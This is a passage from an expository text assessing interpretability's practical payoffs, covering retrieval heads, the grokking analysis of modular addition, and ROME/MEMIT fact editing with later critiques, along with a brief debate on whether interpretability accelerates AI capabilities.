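Another route from copying heads to cheaper models keeps attention and shrinks its memory. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) begins with a test called Needle in a Haystack, in which a tester hides a short statement in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model about it. The study identifies a set of attention heads that find the statement and copy it into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve long-context performance by optimising these heads, describes how to detect them:

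1. Hide the statement in the text and let the model answer.
2. For each token of the answer, find the position in the text to which a given head attends most strongly.
3. Count a hit for that head if the position lies inside the hidden statement and holds the very token that the model is producing.
4. Score the head by how much of the statement it copies in this way, over many tests.

The same heads did this job in a base model and in versions later trained on longer texts or for chat, so engineers would not have to find them again after each round of training. Some methods save memory by discarding most of the KV cache, and the models then get facts from the text wrong. According to the 2024 study, this happens because such methods disable the retrieval heads, so anyone compressing the cache should take those heads into account.

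DuoAttention, a method from later in 2024, follows that advice. It keeps the full cache for the retrieval heads. For the others, it keeps only a short recent stretch and a few tokens from the beginning, which matter because of attention sinks. Its design depends on knowing what particular heads do, unlike the designs of Mamba and Based. An engineer testing only outputs could discover that a compressed model forgets facts, but would not know which heads to leave uncompressed. Compressing one head at a time and checking the answers could identify them, but that would itself be a form of ablation. Retrieval heads are therefore a better example of a payoff than the architectures Potts names, but they came after the critics had made their case.

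### The worry about speeding up AI

These examples are awkward for the many people who study interpretability to make advanced AI safer. Faster generation and longer inputs make AI systems cheaper and more capable, and H3, Hyena, Mamba and Based were not presented as safety improvements. If this was interpretability's most concrete payoff, it improved capabilities rather than safety.

AI safety researchers argued about this online in 2023, after some of them noticed that H3 drew on Anthropic's work. The person who opened the discussion doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, but took them as proof that understanding models can also help improve them, and suggested that researchers might share some findings privately instead of publishing them. One participant went further and judged the whole field harmful on balance, arguing that any advance can serve either safety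 or capabilities, and that capabilities will benefit more because that work is easier and far more people do it. On this view, researchers should study only what bears directly on safety, such as a model's values.

In response to this reasoning, one researcher objected that if there are many easy ways to make AI more capable, one more matters little, while a single workable idea for a hard safety problem could matter a lot. Another thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous, and that discouraging publication would harm a young field more than the leaks would harm the world.

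In 2023 Chan pointed out that no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. Chan and Neel Nanda had also argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the leading models. After reading the Mamba paper, Chan thought this argument was much weaker.

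Chan also noted that anyone who thinks interpretability has produced nothing useful for safety should be equally slow to believe that it has sped up AI. The evidence on H3 and Mamba fits this view, since interpretability contributed only a little to their design and so bears little blame for any speedup they brought. Retrieval heads are a more serious case for people worried about acceleration, because there researchers use knowledge of a network's internals directly to make it run more efficiently.

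## Grokking on modular addition

Research on induction heads influenced new designs despite its incomplete account of the heads, but the fuller explanation of grokking had little such influence. Neel Nanda and four colleagues explained almost completely how a tiny network does modular addition, and used the explanation to show why the network went from memorising its examples to getting every sum right so late in training. Critics have mostly accepted the explanation and asked what an engineer could do with it. Several methods make networks generalise sooner, but most came from people who watched loss curves and adjusted optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights during training.

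### A network that learns late

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any total of 113 or more.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results for operations such as modular addition, then tested them on the missing entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't know in advance that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. An engineer who saw perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy would normally have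 stopped the run long before that.

They picked the settings for this run to show how late the jump could come. In particular, they left out weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. On another task, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the other training techniques they tried. Networks also took longer to generalise when they saw less of the table. At around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%.

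All of this came from comparing training runs, which did not explain what the network was doing during the long stretch when nothing seemed to change.

### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced grokking in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The model reads "a b =" and scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

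The first clue was that activations all over the network rose and fell in regular waves as a or b increased. Power and colleagues had already plotted the output weights of their networks and found the numbers arranged in a circle. Nanda applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. The vectors that represent the input numbers could have used 56 frequencies, but only six had components large enough to matter, and later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of 14 means that adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round a circle.

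Writing w for 2πk/113, where k is the frequency, the algorithm works like this:

1. For each frequency, the network looks up a point on a circle for a, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and another for b. With only 113 possible inputs, it can store these values and never has to calculate a sine.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply the coordinates together and combine them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
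3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine the two results into cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these terms over the five frequencies.

The score for an answer is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where αₖ is the strength of each frequency. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Every cosine then equals 1, which is as large as a cosine can be.

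If a = 100 and b = 50, the ordinary sum is 150, so the answer should be 150 − 113 = 37. On the circle for frequency 14, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, the angle for 37. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because moving 113 steps makes a whole number of turns around the circle and leaves the angle unchanged.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. The table gives the scores for this sum if all five frequencies have a strength of 1.

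| Answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 29 or 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 21 or 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 36 or 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

The waves agree only at the right answer. No wrong answer does better than 21 and 53, which are a long way behind.

Nanda told the podcast AXRP that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to see the network's trigonometric algorithm, and another week or two to refine his understanding of it. Stephen Casper has complained that toy tasks let researchers guess the algorithm in advance. Modular addition is easy to program, but the obvious program doesn't use trigonometry, so the researchers learned something from the weights that they had not assumed. Nanda added that a DeepMind researcher had independently come up with the same algorithm.

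### Testing the explanation

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then made changes to the network that should be harmless if the explanation was right, and one change that should ruin its performance. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
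| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the algorithm uses | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Deleting what the explanation treats as irrelevant made the network better at its task, presumably because remnants of memorisation were adding noise. Ablations like these are the kind of evidence Casper wanted, and the standard account of induction heads had done much worse in a similar test.

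The explanation fits some networks less well. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other amounts of data, other moduli and two-layer networks, the formula usually explained well over 80% of the variation in scores, but in one run it explained only 64%. For networks trained with a moderate amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, it explained 71 to 74%. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the 2022 blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda acknowledged not fully understanding some details even of this model. Researchers have continued to study the details, including, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), exactly how a network combines its waves and how training produces them from random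 starting weights.

### Progress before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for signs of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are numbers that change smoothly while the network's accuracy seems stuck:

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves that the finished algorithm uses and deletes everything else from the network's output. It is low if the algorithm already works.
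- Excluded loss deletes those waves and keeps everything else, and uses only the training examples. It is low if the network can still get by on memorisation.

Applied to saved copies of the network, these measures divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
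| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, the network moves from memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm while its training loss hardly changes. Test loss stays high because, on pairs the network has never seen, the memorising part's confident wrong answers drown out the algorithm's right ones. In the third phase, weight decay removes the memorised answers, which take up a lot of weight and are no longer needed. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the network has learned the algorithm.

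Later work suggests that the algorithm may be present in rough form even earlier, and that training then sharpens it. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), researchers trained simpler networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks never generalised. They then read off the position, or phase, of each neuron's waves and used those phases to build cleaned-up networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals.

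A progress measure would be most useful to an engineer if it warned of a new ability before it appeared. These measures can't do that, because Nanda had to analyse the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. They also give no threshold for how far restricted loss has to fall before the jump. Nanda accepted both criticisms on AXRP and recalled a rough attempt at forecasting that, from epoch 8,000, predicted grokking at 11,000, when it came at 10,500. However, the method worked only with data from the whole run, including the part it was meant to predict. Most progress measures still have this problem, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of the technique.

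The sum of the squared weights is a cruder signal that can be measured without knowing the algorithm. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup. An engineer who plotted it would have seen that something was still changing, but not what was changing.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

A few months after the paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can learn the same sums in other ways. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock. It requires multiplying a's coordinates by b's, which attention makes easy. They trained a version of the transformer, on addition modulo 59, whose attention heads always gave the same weight to every position, and found that it used a different method, which they called the pizza:

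1. The network places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. It takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle.
3. For any given answer, all the halfway points lie close to one line through the centre. The network works out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the point belongs to.

The scores in the pizza algorithm have an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

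If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their halfway point is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The extra factor is then close to zero, and the circle gives almost no information. The pizza network makes up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got 100%. On each of the pizza network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

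Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, and those with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some seemed to mix the two, and many used neither. Only 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

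A small change in design can make a careful analysis of one network wrong about the next, which seriously limits how far an engineer can carry over an explanation. Testing accuracy would not reveal the difference, because all these networks get every sum right. But one of the best ways to tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm needs only the scores the network gives to right answers. Those scores depend on the difference between the two numbers being added, a and b, in a pizza but not in a clock. Zhong and colleagues needed to understand the algorithms to know what to look for, but could then check for it using only the outputs.

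The analysis of addition has also helped with multiplication, which earlier researchers found much harder to interpret because the networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from using the wrong transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one particular number, so multiplying two nonzero numbers is the same as adding their exponents. A transform designed for multiplication shows that the networks use only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and add exponents. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that, leaving out zero, a network cannot distinguish multiplication modulo a prime p from addition modulo p − 1.

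### Why the general rule wins

Nanda's three phases describe how the network changes, but they don't fully explain why it changes when it already gets every training example right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the change comes from two opposing pressures. Training favors larger scores for right answers, because a more confident right answer has a lower loss, while weight decay favors smaller weights. The network eventually relies on the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger scores from smaller weights, even if that circuit takes longer to learn.

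A memorising circuit needs more weight for each example it stores, while a circuit that implements the general rule needs the same weight however many examples there are. Memorising should therefore be more efficient on a very small training set and the general rule more efficient on a large one, with a critical size in between at which they are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported. The first was ungrokking. They trained a network on the whole table until it got everything right, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted. The second was semi-grokking, where the two circuits are so evenly matched that the network generalises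 late and only partly. This was harder to produce, with at least 6 of 200 runs clearly showing it, and their main example ended with 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the closest this line of work comes to a prediction that an engineer could use. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost theirs without any new material. Varma and colleagues got the same result on several other small algorithmic tasks. They have not shown that it happens in large models, where many circuits of different kinds contribute to good performance.

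Varma and colleagues relied partly on the circuit analysis. Nanda and colleagues had already suggested, in an appendix, that memorising gets more complicated with more data while the general rule does not. Their results also gave evidence that a general circuit exists and develops slowly. To measure that circuit's efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained nothing else, so they checked that more than 95% of the size of each network's scores came from the trigonometric waves. Detecting ungrokking, however, requires only measuring test accuracy.

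The theory also depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues called their explanation incomplete and guessed that training itself has a similar, weaker effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a theory of a much simpler model that covers grokking without weight decay, with the delay depending on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argued that the length of the delay was still an open question, which studies of the finished circuits had not answered.

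### Where the practical methods came from

Weight decay is the simplest way to make a network grok sooner, and Power and colleagues had measured its effect before anyone understood the circuit. Nanda's team found that their networks also grokked with dropout, but never with a penalty that pushes individual weights to exactly zero. They speculated that the trigonometric algorithm needs the computation to be spread across many neurons, which weight decay and dropout both encourage. This idea is useful for understanding why some techniques work, but an engineer could have found out which ones work by trying them.

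Grokfast, a 2024 method, also came from the optimisation side. It treats the updates to each weight as a signal over time and amplifies the part that changes slowly. It uses no information about what the network is computing.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) traced some failures to grok to rounding errors. When the score for the right answer is far above all the others, the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and the network stops learning from that example. Their fix changes the arithmetic, so it too does not rely on knowledge of the trigonometric circuit. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) takes a related precaution by fixing the scale of the output weights. Nanda and colleagues had already seen a similar problem when they calculated the loss at lower precision. Many of the updates rounded to zero, and the loss began to spike.

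Two other methods more plausibly come from the circuit. The first is FoNE, a 2025 method for feeding numbers to a language model. It represents each number by sines and cosines that repeat every 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the model starts with a representation that suits arithmetic. Its inventors had previously found that language models use similar waves when they add, as Nanda had suspected in the AXRP interview based on small experiments with ordinary addition. Encoding numbers as waves is an older idea, though, since the first transformers used sines and cosines to mark each token's position. FoNE therefore draws on the analysis of grokking, but an engineer could have reached it another way.

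*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* applies an interpretability result directly to network design. It cites the finding that networks place numbers on a circle, and its main proposal is to change the shape of a network's activation space so that the network can skip the long delay before generalizing. The paper tests this on modular addition and multiplication, however, neither of which requires a neural network.

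Gross and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy without running it on every possible input. A good explanation makes the proof shorter. Their networks picked the largest of several numbers, so the work builds on the general approach rather than the addition circuit, although a follow-up applied the proof method to the neurons of pizza networks, which do modular addition. Such a proof could be valuable for a network with too many possible inputs to check, but for addition modulo 113 a computer can run all 12,769 sums.

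Other researchers have used the circuit as a measuring instrument. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests whether networks trained with different learning rules all learned the same algorithm. The researchers kept or removed particular frequencies and measured the effect on test accuracy. Accuracy alone would not have answered their question, so knowing the circuit let them do something a simpler method couldn't, but the benefit went to other researchers, not engineers.

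### Grokking in large models

The practical value of all this would be much greater if large models grokked, but Nanda and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that they do. They found that grokking depends on a shortage of data. When they trained a network on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. A network trained on only 700 sums grokked. Language models see most of their training text about once, so they are closer to the first case. They do gain some abilities abruptly, as when induction heads form, but in grokking the improvement comes long after the model has fitted its training data.

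*Omnigrok* (2022) describes grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in an unusual training setup, and the jumps were mostly less dramatic than in arithmetic.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains why researchers who look for grokking in language models have to redefine it. The training text is a mixture of sources with repeated and contaminated passages, and the model may have fitted the kind of text it sees before it reaches the later examples. Models also have to generalise to many tasks, possibly at different times, so there is no single test accuracy to track.

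Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, got round some of these problems by counting how often a model had seen the relevant words. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, where only one sentence is correct, and identified the shortest phrase containing the difference. They found delayed generalisation in all five grammatical phenomena they tested. After the delay, directions in the models' activations predicted more accurately whether a sentence was grammatical, and these directions spanned more dimensions.

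This is better evidence than a resemblance between two curves, because the internals change along with the behaviour. But it is much coarser than the analysis of modular addition, which specified the algorithm and the part of the network that carried out each step. It also does not give developers a new way to train a model, and at most gives them a reason to be careful about judging a model's grammar from a copy saved early in training.

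### Casper's verdict and Nanda's defence

Casper singled out this analysis as unusually thorough and thought it left "little room for plausible doubt" about how the network worked. He also included it in a list of studies that had shown fairly little engineering value. He thought researchers should have gone further, for example by using their explanations for debugging or by planting faults and trying to find them. Someone could have planted a fault here by training a network to get a few particular sums wrong, then tested whether an analyst could find it from the weights without trying every sum.

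Nanda and colleagues claimed that reverse engineering "can be invaluable" for understanding how networks train. This is fair for grokking. Their progress measures showed that the network had been building the algorithm for thousands of epochs, whereas before this analysis people could reasonably have thought that it found the answer by chance late in training. The claim is about scientific understanding, though, and they acknowledged that the work took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

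Nanda argued more broadly on AXRP that researchers who can look inside networks should be better placed to solve puzzles about deep learning than people who treat them as black boxes. They can recreate a puzzle in a small network, work out exactly how that network operates, and use what they learn to explain the original. Grokking is a favourable test of this approach because the puzzle first appeared in small networks, so there was little risk that the small version would leave out something important. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Inside View, Nanda warned that people who build theories on toy models often make the mistake of never checking them on real language models.

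Looking back on the blog post, Nanda thought its main achievement was to give the field a proof of concept, one network that had been rigorously reverse-engineered. Nanda found the algorithm and the explanation of grokking "much less interesting". Nanda also thought the work had done a lot to bring people into mechanistic interpretability, but was unsure whether this was good, since plausibly less of the effort on AI safety should go into the field.

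## Locating and editing facts in language models

Work on how language models store facts produced a practical tool straight away, whereas the analysis of grokking explained one small network thoroughly but gave engineers little to use. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) claimed to have found where a model stores a fact, and introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for rewriting the fact at that location. The best-known edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers later tested whether knowing the location had helped with editing, which makes this one of the best-documented cases in the dispute over interpretability's practical payoffs.

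### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of" and Seattle. To find which activations carry the fact, they used a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
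3. Keep the noise, but put back the recorded activation at one token and one layer, then let the model finish its calculation.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer, and note which restorations bring "Seattle" back.

These figures come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who later ran the same procedure. They write the effect of restoring activation v as

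effect(v) = P(Seattle | noisy subject, v restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring late-layer activations at the end of the prompt worked, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. Restoring earlier-layer activations at the last token of the subject also worked, which was a new finding.

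Meng and colleagues then repeated the test with the MLP layers frozen in their noisy state at that token. Restoring the lowest layers now did much less, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The MLP layers in between therefore seemed to perform the important step. They proposed that these middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

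### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle MLP layer as a lookup table. A vector that stands for the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector that stands for its properties (the value) comes out. To put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME works as follows:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the name's last token. This average is the key, k.
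2. It searches for an output vector, v, that makes the model complete the sentence about the tower's location with "Rome". A penalty discourages vectors that change what the model thinks the Eiffel Tower is.
3. It changes the matrix W so that k now produces v, and disturbs the other entries as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Ŵk = v

Here C summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model reads Wikipedia, and Λ is a vector chosen to make the second equation true. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The mathematics comes from earlier work in which Bau and others edited image generators.

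After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, described a train journey from Berlin to the tower that ended in Rome. It also placed the tower across from the Vatican. The edit included neither statement, so the model had done more than memorise a new phrase.

Meng and colleagues tested this on thousands of false facts. The table shows how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the true one, for the original wording and for paraphrases. The "neighbours" columns give the share of similar subjects, such as the Louvre, for which the model still preferred the true answer. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far training can move the weights.

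| Method | GPT-2 XL: edited fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours | GPT-J: edited fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

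Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on paraphrases, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent.

Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, were the first to claim that locating and editing facts was useful to engineers. Their web page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gave "fixing mistakes" as one of two reasons to locate facts, and the paper suggested that practitioners could quickly correct models that are expensive to retrain. But the paper's final version also described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". That stated limit is relevant to criticism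 of ROME as a failed product.

ROME also changes less than the Eiffel Tower example suggests. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the edit worked only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When asked more generally about sights in Rome, the model talked about the Colosseum, and it could still bring up the tower when prompted about Paris. After an edit to a French actress's mother tongue, the model gave the new language when the prompt named her but the old one when the prompt identified her by a film she had been in. An edit to where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage" but did affect some other cheeses. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that a fact and its reverse need separate edits.

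### Whether tracing showed where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly the location tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match held for individual facts.

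They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one. Many seemed to sit outside the layers that people usually edited, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

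Finally, they fitted regressions to see how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect at that layer predicted the score.

| Used to predict the score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer was known, causal tracing results explained an extra 0.1% of the variance in editing success. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers.

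Much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor scores at the last layer tested. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer, so the scores there had little room to vary. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they used another dataset, another model and another way of tracing.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested whether tracing would better predict editing success if the editing task resembled tracing more closely. The tasks included erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to answer correctly despite a noisy subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The noisy-subject task showed the clearest positive relationship, but even there, always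 editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

In "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023), Hase et al. found that tracing where information about a fact travels during a run does not show where to intervene to change that fact, a result they called surprising. They suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer of a transformer adds to the information from the layers before it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation.

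Localisation can be partly defended. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers and to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Meng and colleagues' guess that any middle layer could hold any fact also fits the new result fairly well, though ROME worked over a wider range of layers than they had proposed. Studying the model's internals therefore shaped ROME by suggesting what kind of component to edit and at which token. It did not help choose the layer for a particular fact, and an engineer could find a good layer by trying several.

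Researchers now often skip causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applied ROME at a popular editing toolkit's default layer, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many authors include Bau, took the research on editing single layers as a sign that a layer is too coarse a unit for explaining a network.

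### From one edit to thousands

An engineer who wanted to keep a model up to date would have to change many facts, and ROME changes one at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes a whole batch of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In GPT-J they used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first works out what the activations at layer 8 should be for each new fact. It then goes through the six layers in order, and each one supplies part of the remaining difference. The change to each layer's matrix is

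Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between the wanted outputs and the current ones, and C₀ stands for the facts already there. ROME forces each new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts small errors in exchange for fitting thousands together.

The table shows the results of 10,000 false facts in GPT-J. The fluency score falls when a model repeats itself.

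| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

ROME's scores of about 50% are what random guessing between the two answers would produce, and it had started to degrade at around 32 edits. MEMIT degraded far less, but it took about seven and a half hours, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues said their code was slow because it handled facts one by one, and that much of the work could run in parallel. They wondered whether interpretability-based methods might become "a commonplace alternative" to fine-tuning, a stronger claim of practical value than any they had made for ROME.

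A single batch is still an easier test than corrections made over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J. The model's recall of neighbouring facts got steadily worse, as it had with ROME. With MEMIT, the model forgot gradually for much longer before it broke down, and a single bad edit was less likely to ruin it, but some edits did not take effect.

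Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why small edits do so much harm. A layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the damage in direction k as

Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

where cₖ is the change that the edit causes in that direction, n is the number of sample texts, and σₖ reflects how much the activations normally vary there. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, σ ranged from about 4,900 down to 0.00004, so a tiny change in a quiet direction can be enormous by its usual standards. As R rose over a series of ROME edits, every measure of the edits' quality fell. Both could simply follow from the growing number of edits, however, and for a newer method, AlphaEdit, they found no clear relationship. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a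 hypothesis that others can try to refute.

### Tests under realistic conditions

Early tests made editing look better than it was. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual scoring. When the researchers scored the edited models as they would any question-answering system, one model's average fell to 38.5%.

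Two practices in the older tests caused most of the gap. Testers fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked each next token, so a model that began with the wrong name would still get credit for the rest of "Horacio Coppola". They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. Neither is possible in real use, because nobody has the answer in advance.

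The average is harsh on ROME, because two methods that add new parameters to the model did extremely badly and pulled it down. These are the results for single edits on Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic scoring, paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

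In this model, ROME did better than fine-tuning on the original questions but about the same on paraphrases. In Llama-2, fine-tuning did slightly better on the original questions. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success across the methods dropped to about 10%.

Much of the same team then examined whether fine-tuning had been tested fairly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that editing researchers usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as ordinary fine-tuning does, raised success on 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%, and success on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%. Training on several facts at each step also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

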